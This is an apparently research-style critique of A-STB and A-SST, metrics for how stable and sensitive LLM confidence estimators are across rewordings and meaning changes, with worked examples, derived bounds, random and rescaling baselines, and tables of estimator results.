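Xia and colleagues test mostly on questions with a single reference answer. Such questions should less often have two correct answers that differ in meaning, but some probably do. For example, one test question is "What genre is Amen?", and a television programme can belong to more than one genre.

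### Rival answers that are equally likely

In both counterexamples, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. Sensitivity can also fail when exactly one of two answers is right. Suppose a model's training data gives two birth years for the same person, equally often and in equally good sources. Only one year can be right, but nothing available to the model favours either, so each should get a score of 0.5.

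Equal scores give a better (lower) expected Brier score. If each year has a probability of 0.5, scoring both at 0.5 gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Changing the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 raises it to 0.25 + 0.1² = 0.26, whichever year gets the higher score. Giving the years different scores to satisfy the definition therefore makes the estimator worse on a proper scoring rule, unless it has real evidence to tell them apart.

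Xia and colleagues criticize agreement methods for giving the same score to two contradictory answers that occur equally often. If the frequencies are the best evidence available, the scores should be equal. The criticism is fair only when the model has other information that the frequencies don't reflect.

With more than two rivals, the definition can conflict with the rules of probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes normalization among its conditions for a consistent estimator. Normalization usually means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. If a question has exactly one right answer, the probabilities of the sampled meaning groups can add up to at most 1. Suppose again that ε is 0.1, and that there are five groups whose scores must all differ by more than 0.1. Even if the lowest score is 0, the other four must be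 above 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the total is more than 1 and the scores can't meet both conditions.

Ten samples for a difficult question could easily fall into five or more groups. A tolerance of 0.01 would avoid the conflict, since the scores of ten groups could add up to as little as 0.45. But a difference of 0.02 would then count as sensitivity, and few users would act on a difference that small.

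### Whether sensitivity follows correctness

Xia and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that a change in meaning may signal a change in correctness. The counterexamples are consistent with this claim, because two answers in the same group are always right or wrong together, while answers in different groups sometimes differ in correctness. Averaged over many questions, a good estimator should therefore show larger confidence gaps between groups than within them, even if the gap between groups should be zero on some questions.

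Under the weaker claim, a higher A-SST is no longer always better, because the ideal value depends on the share of comparisons in which the groups differ in correctness. The oracle's A-SST equals this share. An evaluator can find the share only by labelling answers right or wrong, which A-SST was supposed to make unnecessary.

For one check, Xia and colleagues labeled the answers for correctness. They split the pairs of largest and smallest groups into those with the same label and those with different labels, then calculated A-SST separately for each set.

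| Estimator | A-SST, same label | A-SST, different labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.231 | 0.347 | +0.116 |
| SAPLMA | 0.170 | 0.270 | +0.100 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.183 | 0.200 | +0.017 |
| Calib1 | 0.067 | 0.083 | +0.016 |
| Hidden score | 0.040 | 0.046 | +0.006 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 | +0.006 |
| Attention score | 0.028 | 0.033 | +0.005 |
| Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.043 | +0.004 |
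| P(IK) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Boosted probability | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.015 |

They take the results as support for A-SST, but note that the effect appears for only some methods that use the answer. The effect is substantial for P(True) and SAPLMA. For the other eight methods, the change is less than 0.02 in either direction, and P(IK) cannot change at all because it does not use the answer. Sequence likelihood has one of the highest A-SST values, at 0.200, but over 90% of that remains when the two groups have the same label, so its sensitivity evidently has little to do with whether the answers are right.

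Even P(True) has an A-SST of 0.231 on pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, two thirds of its value on pairs where only one is right. The oracle would get 0 on the first kind of pair. Most of those pairs presumably contain two wrong answers, since two right answers with different meanings should be rare in these datasets. If so, A-SST rewards an estimator for giving different confidence to two wrong answers, which does not help identify a right answer.

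Two wrong answers can deserve different confidence scores, because an estimator has to work without knowing which answers are right and its evidence may favour one over the other. For someone unsure of the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a more reasonable guess than "Vienna", so scores of 0.3 and 0.01 would be better than 0.15 for each, although both cities are wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses this distinction in a test of verbalized confidence, which presents the model with its own answer, the reference answer, a plausible wrong answer or an answer of the wrong type. A score that could not separate the last two would leave out useful information.

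The 0.231 could come from sensible differences in plausibility, from arbitrary ones, or from both. To tell which, we would need to know whether the wrong answers with higher scores belong to a class that is right more often. The published averages do not show this, or how often the labels differed. The overall A-SST of P(True), 0.228, is slightly below both of its values in the table. An average over the same pairs could not be lower than both, so Xia and colleagues must have averaged the two sets of results differently.

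The difference between the two columns is better evidence than either column alone, because it shows whether score gaps grow when one answer is right and the other is wrong. But it does not show whether the right answer has the higher score.

### When the scores are the wrong way round

A-SST uses absolute differences, so it does not depend on which score is higher. Replacing every score c with 1 − c would turn a good estimator into a harmful one without changing its A-SST. In the worked example, the scores would become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one group and 0.6 and 0.8 in the other, and the result would still be 0.411. A-STB would not change either, because it is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores in the largest group, and reversing the scores does not change their spread.

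This happens with a real model on Xia and colleagues' question about the type of lens that is thicker at the edges. The table below adds the two measures to the scores for all ten estimators.

| Estimator | "Convex" (wrong) | "Concave lens" / "Concave" (right) | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P(True) | 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
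| SAPLMA | 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Hidden score | 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Calib1 | 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| P(IK) | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

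Verbalized confidence gets perfect A-STB and A-SST, even though the model gave the wrong answer a confidence of 1 and the right answer a confidence of 0 in both wordings. The oracle would give the opposite scores and get the same A-STB and A-SST. Their Brier scores differ, at 0 for the oracle and 1, the worst possible value, for verbalized confidence.

The problem also affects estimators other than verbalized confidence. The three estimators with the highest A-SST all give the wrong answer a higher score than at least one wording of the right answer, as do the hidden score and Calib1. Only sequence likelihood and Platt scaling ever score a right answer above the wrong one, and only for "Concave".

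SAPLMA is sensitive here for a different reason. It scores "Concave" at 1.00, the same as the wrong answer, and "Concave lens" at 0.07. Its scores for right and wrong answers therefore differ only because of the word "lens", which does not change the meaning. Xia and colleagues suggest that this happens because SAPLMA relies on the last token, which differs between the two right answers. The instability lowers SAPLMA's A-STB on this question to 0.60, the lowest of the ten estimators, but its A-SST is still the third highest, so subtracting the differences within the largest group did not remove the effect of wording.

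In another case, the scores favor the correct answer. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family named the capital of Cao Wei, a third-century Chinese state. P(True) was 1.00 for the correct answer, Luoyang, in both Latin letters and Chinese characters, and 0.00 for a different answer. Its A-STB and A-SST were both 1.00, the same as those of verbalized confidence on the lens question. Verbalized confidence also favored Luoyang, with 0.95 for both forms and 0.85 for the other answer, but its A-SST was only 0.10. The A-SST of verbalized confidence was therefore ten times higher on the lens question, where a wrong answer received full confidence, than on the Cao Wei question, where the correct answer scored modestly higher.

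Neither a few cases nor A-SST can show how often estimators reverse the order. That requires metrics that use correctness labels.

### What a random score earns

The first version of the preprint included a random score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each answer. Its average A-SST over nine language models was 0.091. P(True) (0.229) and sequence likelihood (0.194) scored higher, while Calib1 (0.072), verbalized confidence (0.065) and Platt scaling (0.045) scored lower. Xia and colleagues concluded that only P(True) and sequence likelihood distinguish different answers effectively.

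Random confidence scores get more than 0 on this measure, even though they are unrelated to meaning and differ by as much on average within a group as between groups. Xia and colleagues do not explain why, but the reasons follow from the formula.

One is the comparison of each answer with itself. Two independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so Δ(largest, smallest) averages 1/3. In a group of n answers, however, n of the n² pairs match an answer with itself and have a difference of 0. The average within the group is therefore

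(1/3) × (n² − n)/n² = 1/3 − 1/(3n),

and subtracting it from 1/3 leaves 1/(3n). With ten answers in at least two groups, n is at most 9, so the self-comparisons add at least 0.037. They add 0.067 when n is 5. If all ten answers differ in meaning, n is 1 and they add the full 0.333.

The absolute value around the whole difference raises A-SST further when scores are random. On some questions, random scores differ more within the largest group than between the groups, which makes the difference negative. Suppose the largest group has scores of 0, 0 and 1, and the smallest has one answer with a score of 0. The average difference is 1/3 between the groups and 4/9 within the largest, so the result is −1/9 before taking the absolute value and +1/9 after. Chance differences in opposite directions therefore add up instead of cancelling.

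This second effect is easiest to calculate when one group is so large that self-comparisons no longer matter and the smallest group has a single answer. If that answer has score u, its average distance from a uniform random score is u² − u + 1/2. Subtracting the 1/3 expected within the large group gives u² − u + 1/6, which ranges from 1/6 when u is 0 or 1 to −1/12 when u is 1/2. The average of this difference over all values of u is 0, but the average of its absolute value is 1/(9√3), or 0.064. Since real samples combine the two effects, 0.091 is a plausible value for pure noise.

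Another result in the first version fits this explanation. When Xia and colleagues compared the largest group with all the other answers instead of only the smallest group, the random score's A-SST fell from 0.091 to 0.084. Comparing with more answers averages out some of the chance variation but doesn't change the effect of the self-comparisons.

Any estimator whose scores vary within the largest group gets a similar bonus. In the worked example, leaving out the three self-comparisons would raise the average difference within the group from 0.089 to 0.133 and lower A-SST from 0.411 to 0.367. A perfectly stable estimator gets no bonus, because its scores within the group do not differ. Leaving out the self-comparisons and also removing the outer absolute value would make the random score's expected result exactly 0 whenever the largest group has at least two answers.

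An A-SST below 0.091 still doesn't mean that an estimator is worse than random. The measure depends on the range of the scores, so halving every score halves A-SST. A random score between 0.6 and 0.7 would have an average A-SST of about 0.009, and Platt scaling often keeps its scores in a range nearly that narrow. In the first version's results, Platt scaling had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.49 for the random score, so its scores did contain information about correctness. A fairer baseline for any estimator would be its own scores, shuffled at random among the sampled answers to each question, because shuffling keeps the range of the scores but breaks any link with meaning.

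## Whether stability and sensitivity must be traded against each other

Among existing estimators, those with a high A-STB tend to have a low A-SST. Xia and colleagues report a Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, of −0.795 between the two measures across estimators and models, with an interval from −0.824 to −0.764. Tau is the share of pairs of results that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, −0.795 means that about nine pairs in ten are in opposite orders.

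An estimator can be both stable and sensitive, even though a correlation this strong suggests that it must give up one to gain the other. Much of the correlation arises because both measures depend on how widely an estimator spreads its scores.

### The pattern within a single estimator

An unavoidable trade-off should also appear when the estimator stays the same and only the language model changes. The first version of the preprint reports A-STB and A-SST for five estimators on each of nine models, which gives 36 pairs of models per estimator. The following counts come from those figures but are not in the paper.

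| Estimator | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Sequence likelihood | 9 | 25 | 2 |
| Platt scaling | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| Calib1 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| P(True) | 17 | 18 | 1 |

Across nine models from five families, those whose verbalized confidence is more stable when an answer is reworded almost always have scores that are less sensitive to changes in meaning. There is no such pattern for P(True). The sample is small, but if the trade-off were general, it should appear with P(True) too.

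On average over the nine models, P(True) was both more stable than sequence likelihood (0.985 against 0.973) and more sensitive (0.229 against 0.194). In each of the other nine pairs of estimators, the more stable estimator was less sensitive.

### An estimator that meets both criteria

An estimator is both stable and sensitive if it gives every answer in a meaning group the same score and gives different groups scores more than ε apart. P(True) did this for GPT-4o on a question about what the egg cell leaves shortly before fertilization. It gave 1.00 to all eight versions of the right answer, "Ovary", and 0.00 to both samples of "Fallopian tube", so its A-STB and A-SST were both 1.00.

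Anyone who can sort the answers into groups can make any estimator perfectly stable by replacing each score with its group's average. In the earlier example, the largest group had scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the smallest had 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging turns these into 0.8 and 0.3. A-STB rises from 0.918 to 1, and A-SST rises from 0.411 to 0.5 because the largest group no longer has any internal difference to subtract. A-SST always rises when the scores of the two groups do not overlap and the scores in the largest group vary.

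Averaging also improves the Brier score. All answers in a group are right or wrong together, so they share an outcome a, and the mean squared distance from it is

mean of (c − a)² = (mean of c − a)² + variance of c within the group.

Averaging removes the variance and leaves the other term unchanged. In the largest group of the example, the Brier score falls by 0.0067 whether the answers are right or wrong. Variation due to wording therefore only worsens the Brier score, and removing it does not reduce sensitivity here.

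This approach requires extra sampling and a judge, which methods that score one answer at a time do not need. If the same judge also grouped the answers for the evaluation, A-STB would be 1 by construction and would no longer test anything.

The formulas do not require a trade-off between stability and sensitivity either. An A-SST of 1, the highest sensitivity, is possible on a question only if every score in the largest group is at one end of the scale and every score in the smallest is at the other, which makes the largest group perfectly stable. Now suppose half the scores in the largest group are 0 and half are 1, the least stable arrangement possible. Any score in the smallest group is then 0.5 away from them on average. The average difference within the largest group is also 0.5, so A-SST is 0 and no sensitivity is measured.

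### How large the tolerance can be

The definitions do compete for space on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the sampled answers form L meaning groups. When the groups are in order of score, there are L − 1 gaps between neighbours, each larger than ε, and they must fit between 0 and 1. Therefore

ε < 1/(L − 1).

The limit is tighter if at most one of the answers can be right and the scores are meant to be probabilities, because the scores can then add up to at most 1. The lowest score is at least 0, the next is above ε, the next above 2ε, and so on up to (L − 1)ε. These minimum values add up to εL(L − 1)/2, so

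ε < 2/(L(L − 1)).

| Meaning groups | Limit on ε from the range of the scores | Limit on ε if at most one answer can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.022 |

Both limits come from sensitivity alone, so they apply even to a perfectly stable estimator. If the scores within each group spread over the full width ε that the definition of stability allows, the L groups and the L − 1 gaps between them must all fit on the scale, so ε must be below 1/(2L − 1). For ten groups, that lowers the first limit from 0.11 to 0.053. A more stable estimator therefore leaves more of the scale for the gaps between groups, which allows it to be more sensitive.

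In practice, scores for different answers can be much closer together than these limits require. Mistral's answers to "What genre is Amen?" form five groups: R&B, gospel, drama, rap rock and reggae. The sequence likelihood was 0.56 for "Gospel" and 0.57 for "Reggae", so the definition of sensitivity holds only if ε is below about 0.01. P(True) also had two groups only 0.01 apart, yet its A-SST on this question was 0.72, the difference between "R&B" at 0.03 and "Drama" at 0.75. "Rap Rock" and "Reggae" were as small as "Drama", with one answer each, and using "Reggae" instead of "Drama" would have given 0.02.

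#### A lower bound on A-SST

An estimator that meets both definitions must have an A-SST of at least ε/2. This follows from the formula and the tolerance ε by a simple argument.

Stability means that all scores in the largest group lie within an interval no wider than ε. The average difference within that group, counting self-comparisons as the formula does, is therefore at most ε/2, which it reaches when half of the scores are at each end of the interval. Sensitivity means that every score in the largest group differs from every score in the smallest group by more than ε. A-SST is the average difference between these two groups minus the average difference within the largest group, so if both conditions hold, it must be above ε − ε/2 = ε/2.

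Even this bound is too cautious, because scores at the far end of the interval are also further from the smallest group. Suppose that a share q of the largest group is at the far end of an interval of width ε and the rest is at the near end. The average difference between the groups is then above ε + qε, and the average difference within the largest group is 2q(1 − q)ε. Subtracting gives

A-SST > ε − q(1 − 2q)ε.

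The right-hand side is smallest at q = 1/4, where it equals 7ε/8. No other arrangement of scores in the interval gives a lower value. For example, suppose ε = 0.1, the largest group has scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the smallest has one score just above 0.6. The average difference is just above 0.125 between the groups and 0.0375 within the largest, and subtracting the second from the first gives just above 0.0875.

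Under this bound, Platt scaling, which had an average A-SST of 0.045 in the first version, could meet both definitions on every question only if ε were below 0.051 (0.045 × 8/7). For P(True), which averaged 0.229, ε would have to be below 0.262. An estimator with a low A-SST can therefore meet both definitions only at small tolerances, but a high A-SST does not prove that an estimator meets them, as the question about "Amen" shows.

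### What rescaling does to the measures

If the criteria are compatible, the correlation of −0.795 must come from the estimators or the measures. Multiplying every score by a positive number k also multiplies every difference between scores and every standard deviation by k. When k is below 1, A-STB rises and A-SST falls, although the estimator still ranks the answers in the same order. The effect in the worked example with five scores is as follows.

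| Scores multiplied by | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.206 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The first three of these four versions contain the same information, and a user could convert one into another with a single multiplication. Yet comparing all four would give a Kendall's tau of −1, which looks like a perfect trade-off.

#### Platt scaling as a test

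The same effect appears in real results with Platt scaling, which passes the sequence likelihood through an increasing curve and so keeps the order of the answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Xia and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.68 both before and after scaling, while A-STB rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and A-SST fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Judged by A-STB and A-SST alone, Platt scaling would seem to have traded sensitivity for stability.

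The results are similar on all four datasets and for both instruction-tuned models and reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer). In each cell with an arrow, the first number is for sequence likelihood and the second is for Platt scaling.

| Dataset | Models | AUROC of both | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned | 0.71 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
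| Natural Questions | Reasoning | 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.03 |
| SciQ | Instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| SciQ | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | Reasoning | 0.76 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| PopQA | Instruction-tuned | 0.83 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.21 → 0.04 |
| PopQA | Reasoning | 0.88 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.03 |

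The A-STB values in this breakdown are inconsistent with the overall results. Sequence likelihood has values of 0.97 and 0.94 on SciQ for the two types of model, both above the overall 0.92, and Xia and colleagues do not explain why. The change is in the same direction in both sets of figures, so the conclusion about rescaling does not depend on which set is right.

GPT-4o's answers to the question about the egg cell, or oocyte, show how the curve works on a single question. The sequence likelihood was between 0.78 and 0.85 for "Ovary", between 0.58 and 0.61 for "Ovary." with a full stop, 0.44 for "The ovary." and 0.75 for the wrong answer, "Fallopian tube." (Identical strings got slightly different scores, probably because GPT-4o's computations are not fully repeatable.) Platt scaling compressed the scores for the right answer from 0.44–0.85 to 0.62–0.71, and gave the wrong answer 0.69.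 A-STB rose from 0.87 to 0.97.

This gain makes no difference to a system that sets its threshold to suit the scores. With a threshold of 0.70 on the sequence likelihood, the system would accept the four answers without a full stop and reject the other four right answers. A threshold of 0.68 after Platt scaling accepts and rejects the same answers. In both cases the user sees the right answer only when it is written without a full stop, and the system also accepts the wrong answer.

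### A ratio that does not depend on scale

One way to remove the effect of scale is to divide A-SST by 1 − A-STB, the average standard deviation within the largest group. Rescaling multiplies both by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is 5.0 in the first three rows of the rescaling example and undefined in the last, where both quantities are 0. Xia and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but it can be calculated from the first version's results for GPT-4o.

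| Estimator | 1 − A-STB | A-SST | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.013 | 0.219 | 16.8 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.015 | 0.105 | 7.0 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.041 | 0.208 | 5.1 |
| Platt scaling | 0.009 | 0.046 | 5.1 |
| Calib1 | 0.023 | 0.087 | 3.8 |
| Random score | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.35 |

Sequence likelihood and Platt scaling are far apart on both published measures but have the same ratio. The random score's ratio is far below that of every real estimator, although its A-SST equals Calib1's and is almost twice that of Platt scaling. The noise that raises the random score's A-SST also raises its standard deviation, so dividing A-SST by standard deviation gives a low ratio.

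The match between sequence likelihood and Platt scaling holds for all nine models, not just GPT-4o. In each model, Platt scaling's A-SST was 22% to 24% of the value for sequence likelihood, and its average standard deviation was 21% to 25%. In effect, Platt scaling shrank the differences between scores to a little less than a quarter of their size.

One complication is that Platt scaling had a higher average AUROC than sequence likelihood in the first version (0.77 against 0.73). A single increasing curve could not cause this difference. Separate curves for the four datasets could cause it, because they would change the order of answers from different datasets when pooled. They would not affect the comparison of ratios, since all answers to one question would still pass through the same curve.

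The ratio also helps explain the correlation. If every estimator had the same ratio r, A-SST would equal r(1 − A-STB), and estimators that differed in spread would rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. In the first version's averages over nine models, A-SST varies by a factor of five among the five estimators, from 0.045 to 0.229, but the ratio by only a factor of two, from about 7 to 15. The estimators therefore differ more in how far they spread their scores than in how much of that spread follows meaning.

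The exact ratios are not very reliable. They divide one average by another rather than averaging the ratio over questions, and the two averages cover partly different questions. The denominator is also so small that a slight change in A-STB changes the ratio a lot. For GPT-4o, the current version's figures give ratios of 18.8 for P(True), 7.3 for verbalized confidence, 2.6 for both sequence likelihood and Platt scaling, and 2.3 for Calib1. The order is the same as before, but the ratio for sequence likelihood is about half as large.

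#### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, a more established statistic, has the same property. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups rather than within them. It ranges from 0, when the groups have the same average, to 1, when all the variation is between groups. The share of resolution between questions, which was 1/3 in the simulation, is the same kind of quantity, but it is calculated for correctness instead of confidence, with questions as the groups.

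For the five scores in the worked example, the overall variance is 0.068 and the variance between the groups is 0.060. The between-group share is therefore 0.88, and halving every score doesn't change it. On GPT-4o's answers about the oocyte, the share is 1 for P(True) but about 0.05 for both sequence likelihood and Platt scaling, so almost all the variation in those two scores comes from wording or from unrepeatable computations.

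The intraclass correlation uses all the meaning groups, and its squared differences need no correction for comparing an answer with itself. With few answers, however, this simple form would still give a value above 0 for random scores, because group averages differ by chance. A standard version corrects for the number of answers in each group. Neither version measures whether correct answers have higher scores.

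A score computed from the question alone, such as P(IK), is the same for every answer to that question, so its intraclass correlation is undefined, as is the ratio. An evaluator who used either measure would also have to report how much the scores vary. Otherwise, P(IK) would be excluded from the comparison when it should be counted as failing.

### When the size of the difference matters

A defender of A-SST could reply that users see the raw scores. An estimator that gives the right answer 0.701 and the wrong one 0.700 has a perfect intraclass correlation, but a person who reads "70%" beside both answers can't tell which is right. Similarly, if a company requires a person to check every answer with a confidence below 0.8, and an estimator's scores never go above 0.75, a person will have to check every answer.

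The published scores for the oocyte question suggest that Platt scaling can have this effect. A curve that fits them would turn a sequence likelihood of 0 into a confidence of about 0.51 and a likelihood of 1 into about 0.74, so no answer could pass a threshold of 0.8.

But this outcome is correct if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains. A system should then answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies p > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.8. Xia and colleagues fit the curve's two parameters by minimizing the squared distance between confidence and correctness, so the curve is nearly flat when sequence likelihood is only weakly related to whether an answer is right. Spreading the scores would raise A-SST and let some answers pass the threshold, but those answers would be wrong more often than the company's rule allows.

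The absolute size of a difference between confidence scores matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold, but the right size depends on the evidence. If the answers in one group are right 70% of the time and those in another 60% of the time, their scores should differ by 0.1, even though a difference of 0.5 would get a better result on A-SST alone. An evaluator can check the size with the Brier score, which penalises differences that are too large or too small, and use a scale-free measure to see how much of the variation in scores accompanies changes in meaning.

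### An older trade-off in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have found a conflict between similar goals, and the cause they identify helps to show when a trade-off is real. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, compare two ways in which a small change to an image can mislead a classifier. In one, the change does not affect what the image shows, but the classifier changes its label. This resembles a failure of stability. In the other, the change turns the image into something else, but the classifier keeps its old label. This resembles a failure of sensitivity. (The paper's own terms run the other way, since it blames the first failure on too much sensitivity and the second on too much invariance.)

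Many defences against the first failure train a classifier to keep its label under any change to the pixels up to a fixed size. Tramèr and colleagues found that these defences make the second failure worse. They altered handwritten digits within such limits, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and asked 40 people to label the results. On images that people read as a different digit after a small number of pixels changed, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, compared with between 27% and 58% for the defended networks.

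A mathematical proof showed that, for 87% of test images, one network would keep its correct label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand within this limit, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but keeping the original label was a mistake for these images.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to how the defences measure distance. They call a distance aligned if any two images with the same true label are closer together than any two with different labels. Pixel distance is not aligned, so some image x has a near neighbour with a different label and a more distant one with the same label. A classifier that keeps its label only within a small radius of x may get the distant image wrong, while one that keeps it within a radius large enough to include the distant image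 must get the near one wrong. A perfect classifier would get both right, so the goals are compatible.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates that stability and sensitivity are compatible, using a linear classifier, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction limits how strongly the output can react to a small change. The smallest factor, and any directions the matrix flattens completely, determine which changes the classifier misses. The two factors can vary independently. But multiplying the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 shrinks both, so the output reacts less to meaningless and meaningful changes alike, as rescaled confidence scores do.

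Training can also ease the conflict without removing it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted, as well as on digits with altered pixels, and these networks' labels matched people's more often. Those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training on both kinds of misleading image at once gave the best accuracy over a wide range of weightings of the two. However, the images whose true label had changed were created with only one algorithm.

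A confidence estimator that judged similarity by wording would have to trade stability against sensitivity. "1995" and "1996" differ by one character but have different meanings, while "USA" and "the United States" have the same meaning but share almost no text. If the estimator gave similar scores to similar strings, any standard of similarity loose enough to match the two names would also match the two years. Sequence likelihood also depends on wording because it is the probability of a particular string.

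Meaning groups avoid this problem because they do not rely on distance between strings. For images, Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example. Grouping answers by meaning is easier than finding the correct answer. A judge can tell that "Paris" and "Lyon" are different answers, and that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are the same, without knowing which city is the capital of France.

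## How existing estimators score, and why most barely react to the answer

On real questions, seven of the ten estimators that Xia and colleagues tested have an average A-SST of 0.08 or less on every dataset. The other three, P(True), SAPLMA and sequence likelihood, reach as high as 0.28. A-STB is at least 0.89 throughout. Each estimator's inputs and the spread of its scores explain most of this pattern.

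### The revised study

Eleven models from five families supplied the answers: Qwen 2.5 (14, 32 and 72 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7, 13 and 32 billion), Mistral (a 123-billion model and two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and GPT-4o. OpenAI gives outsiders only limited access to GPT-4o's token probabilities and none to its internal state, so Xia and colleagues tested only five estimators on it.

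The questions come from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. Xia and colleagues took 2,000 training questions from each dataset to fit the estimators that need marked examples, and 1,000 others for the test. Each model answered every test question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely than they are in the model's own distribution.

GPT-4o then sorted the ten answers into meaning groups. Two people and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, checked 200 of these groupings. The people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of them, GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%, and all three approved 88.4%, which leaves about one in nine disputed. If GPT-4o puts two different answers in one group, an estimator that rightly scores them differently gets a lower A-STB score.

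The table gives averages over the models. Lower is better for ECE and higher for the other measures.

| Estimator | SciQ: AUROC | ECE | A-STB | A-SST | PopQA: AUROC | ECE | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
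| Calib1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
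| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

### P(IK) and the average rank

P(IK) ignores the answer, so the formulas give it an A-STB of 1.00 and an A-SST of 0.00, and Xia and colleagues found these values on every dataset. Its pooled AUROC is still respectable, reaching 0.82 on PopQA, slightly above P(True), which judges each answer separately. Like the question-only score in the simulation, P(IK) gains AUROC by distinguishing questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong.

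*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model gives before answering, which estimates the chance that it will solve the question, from the confidence it gives afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is correct. It proposes training the two against different targets. P(IK) is the first kind, so an A-SST of 0 doesn't show that it estimates its own target badly. Xia and colleagues recommend sensitive estimators for systems that pass doubtful cases to a stronger model, but these systems could also use P(IK), and could do so before the weaker model has spent any time on an answer.

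More surprisingly, P(IK) comes first in the overall ranking by Xia and colleagues, which uses the mean reciprocal rank. For each dataset and each of six measures (ECE, Brier score, AUROC, prompt robustness, A-STB and A-SST), an estimator scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/10 for last. Its overall score is the average of these scores.

This kind of average gives first places a lot of weight. One first place and one last place average 0.55, more than the 0.50 for two second places. P(IK) always ranks first on A-STB because no estimator can score above 1.00. Its last place on A-SST lowers its average only slightly, since ranking fifth instead of tenth would have raised that entry only from 0.10 to 0.20. In the published figures, A-STB alone accounts for over 40% of P(IK)'s total.

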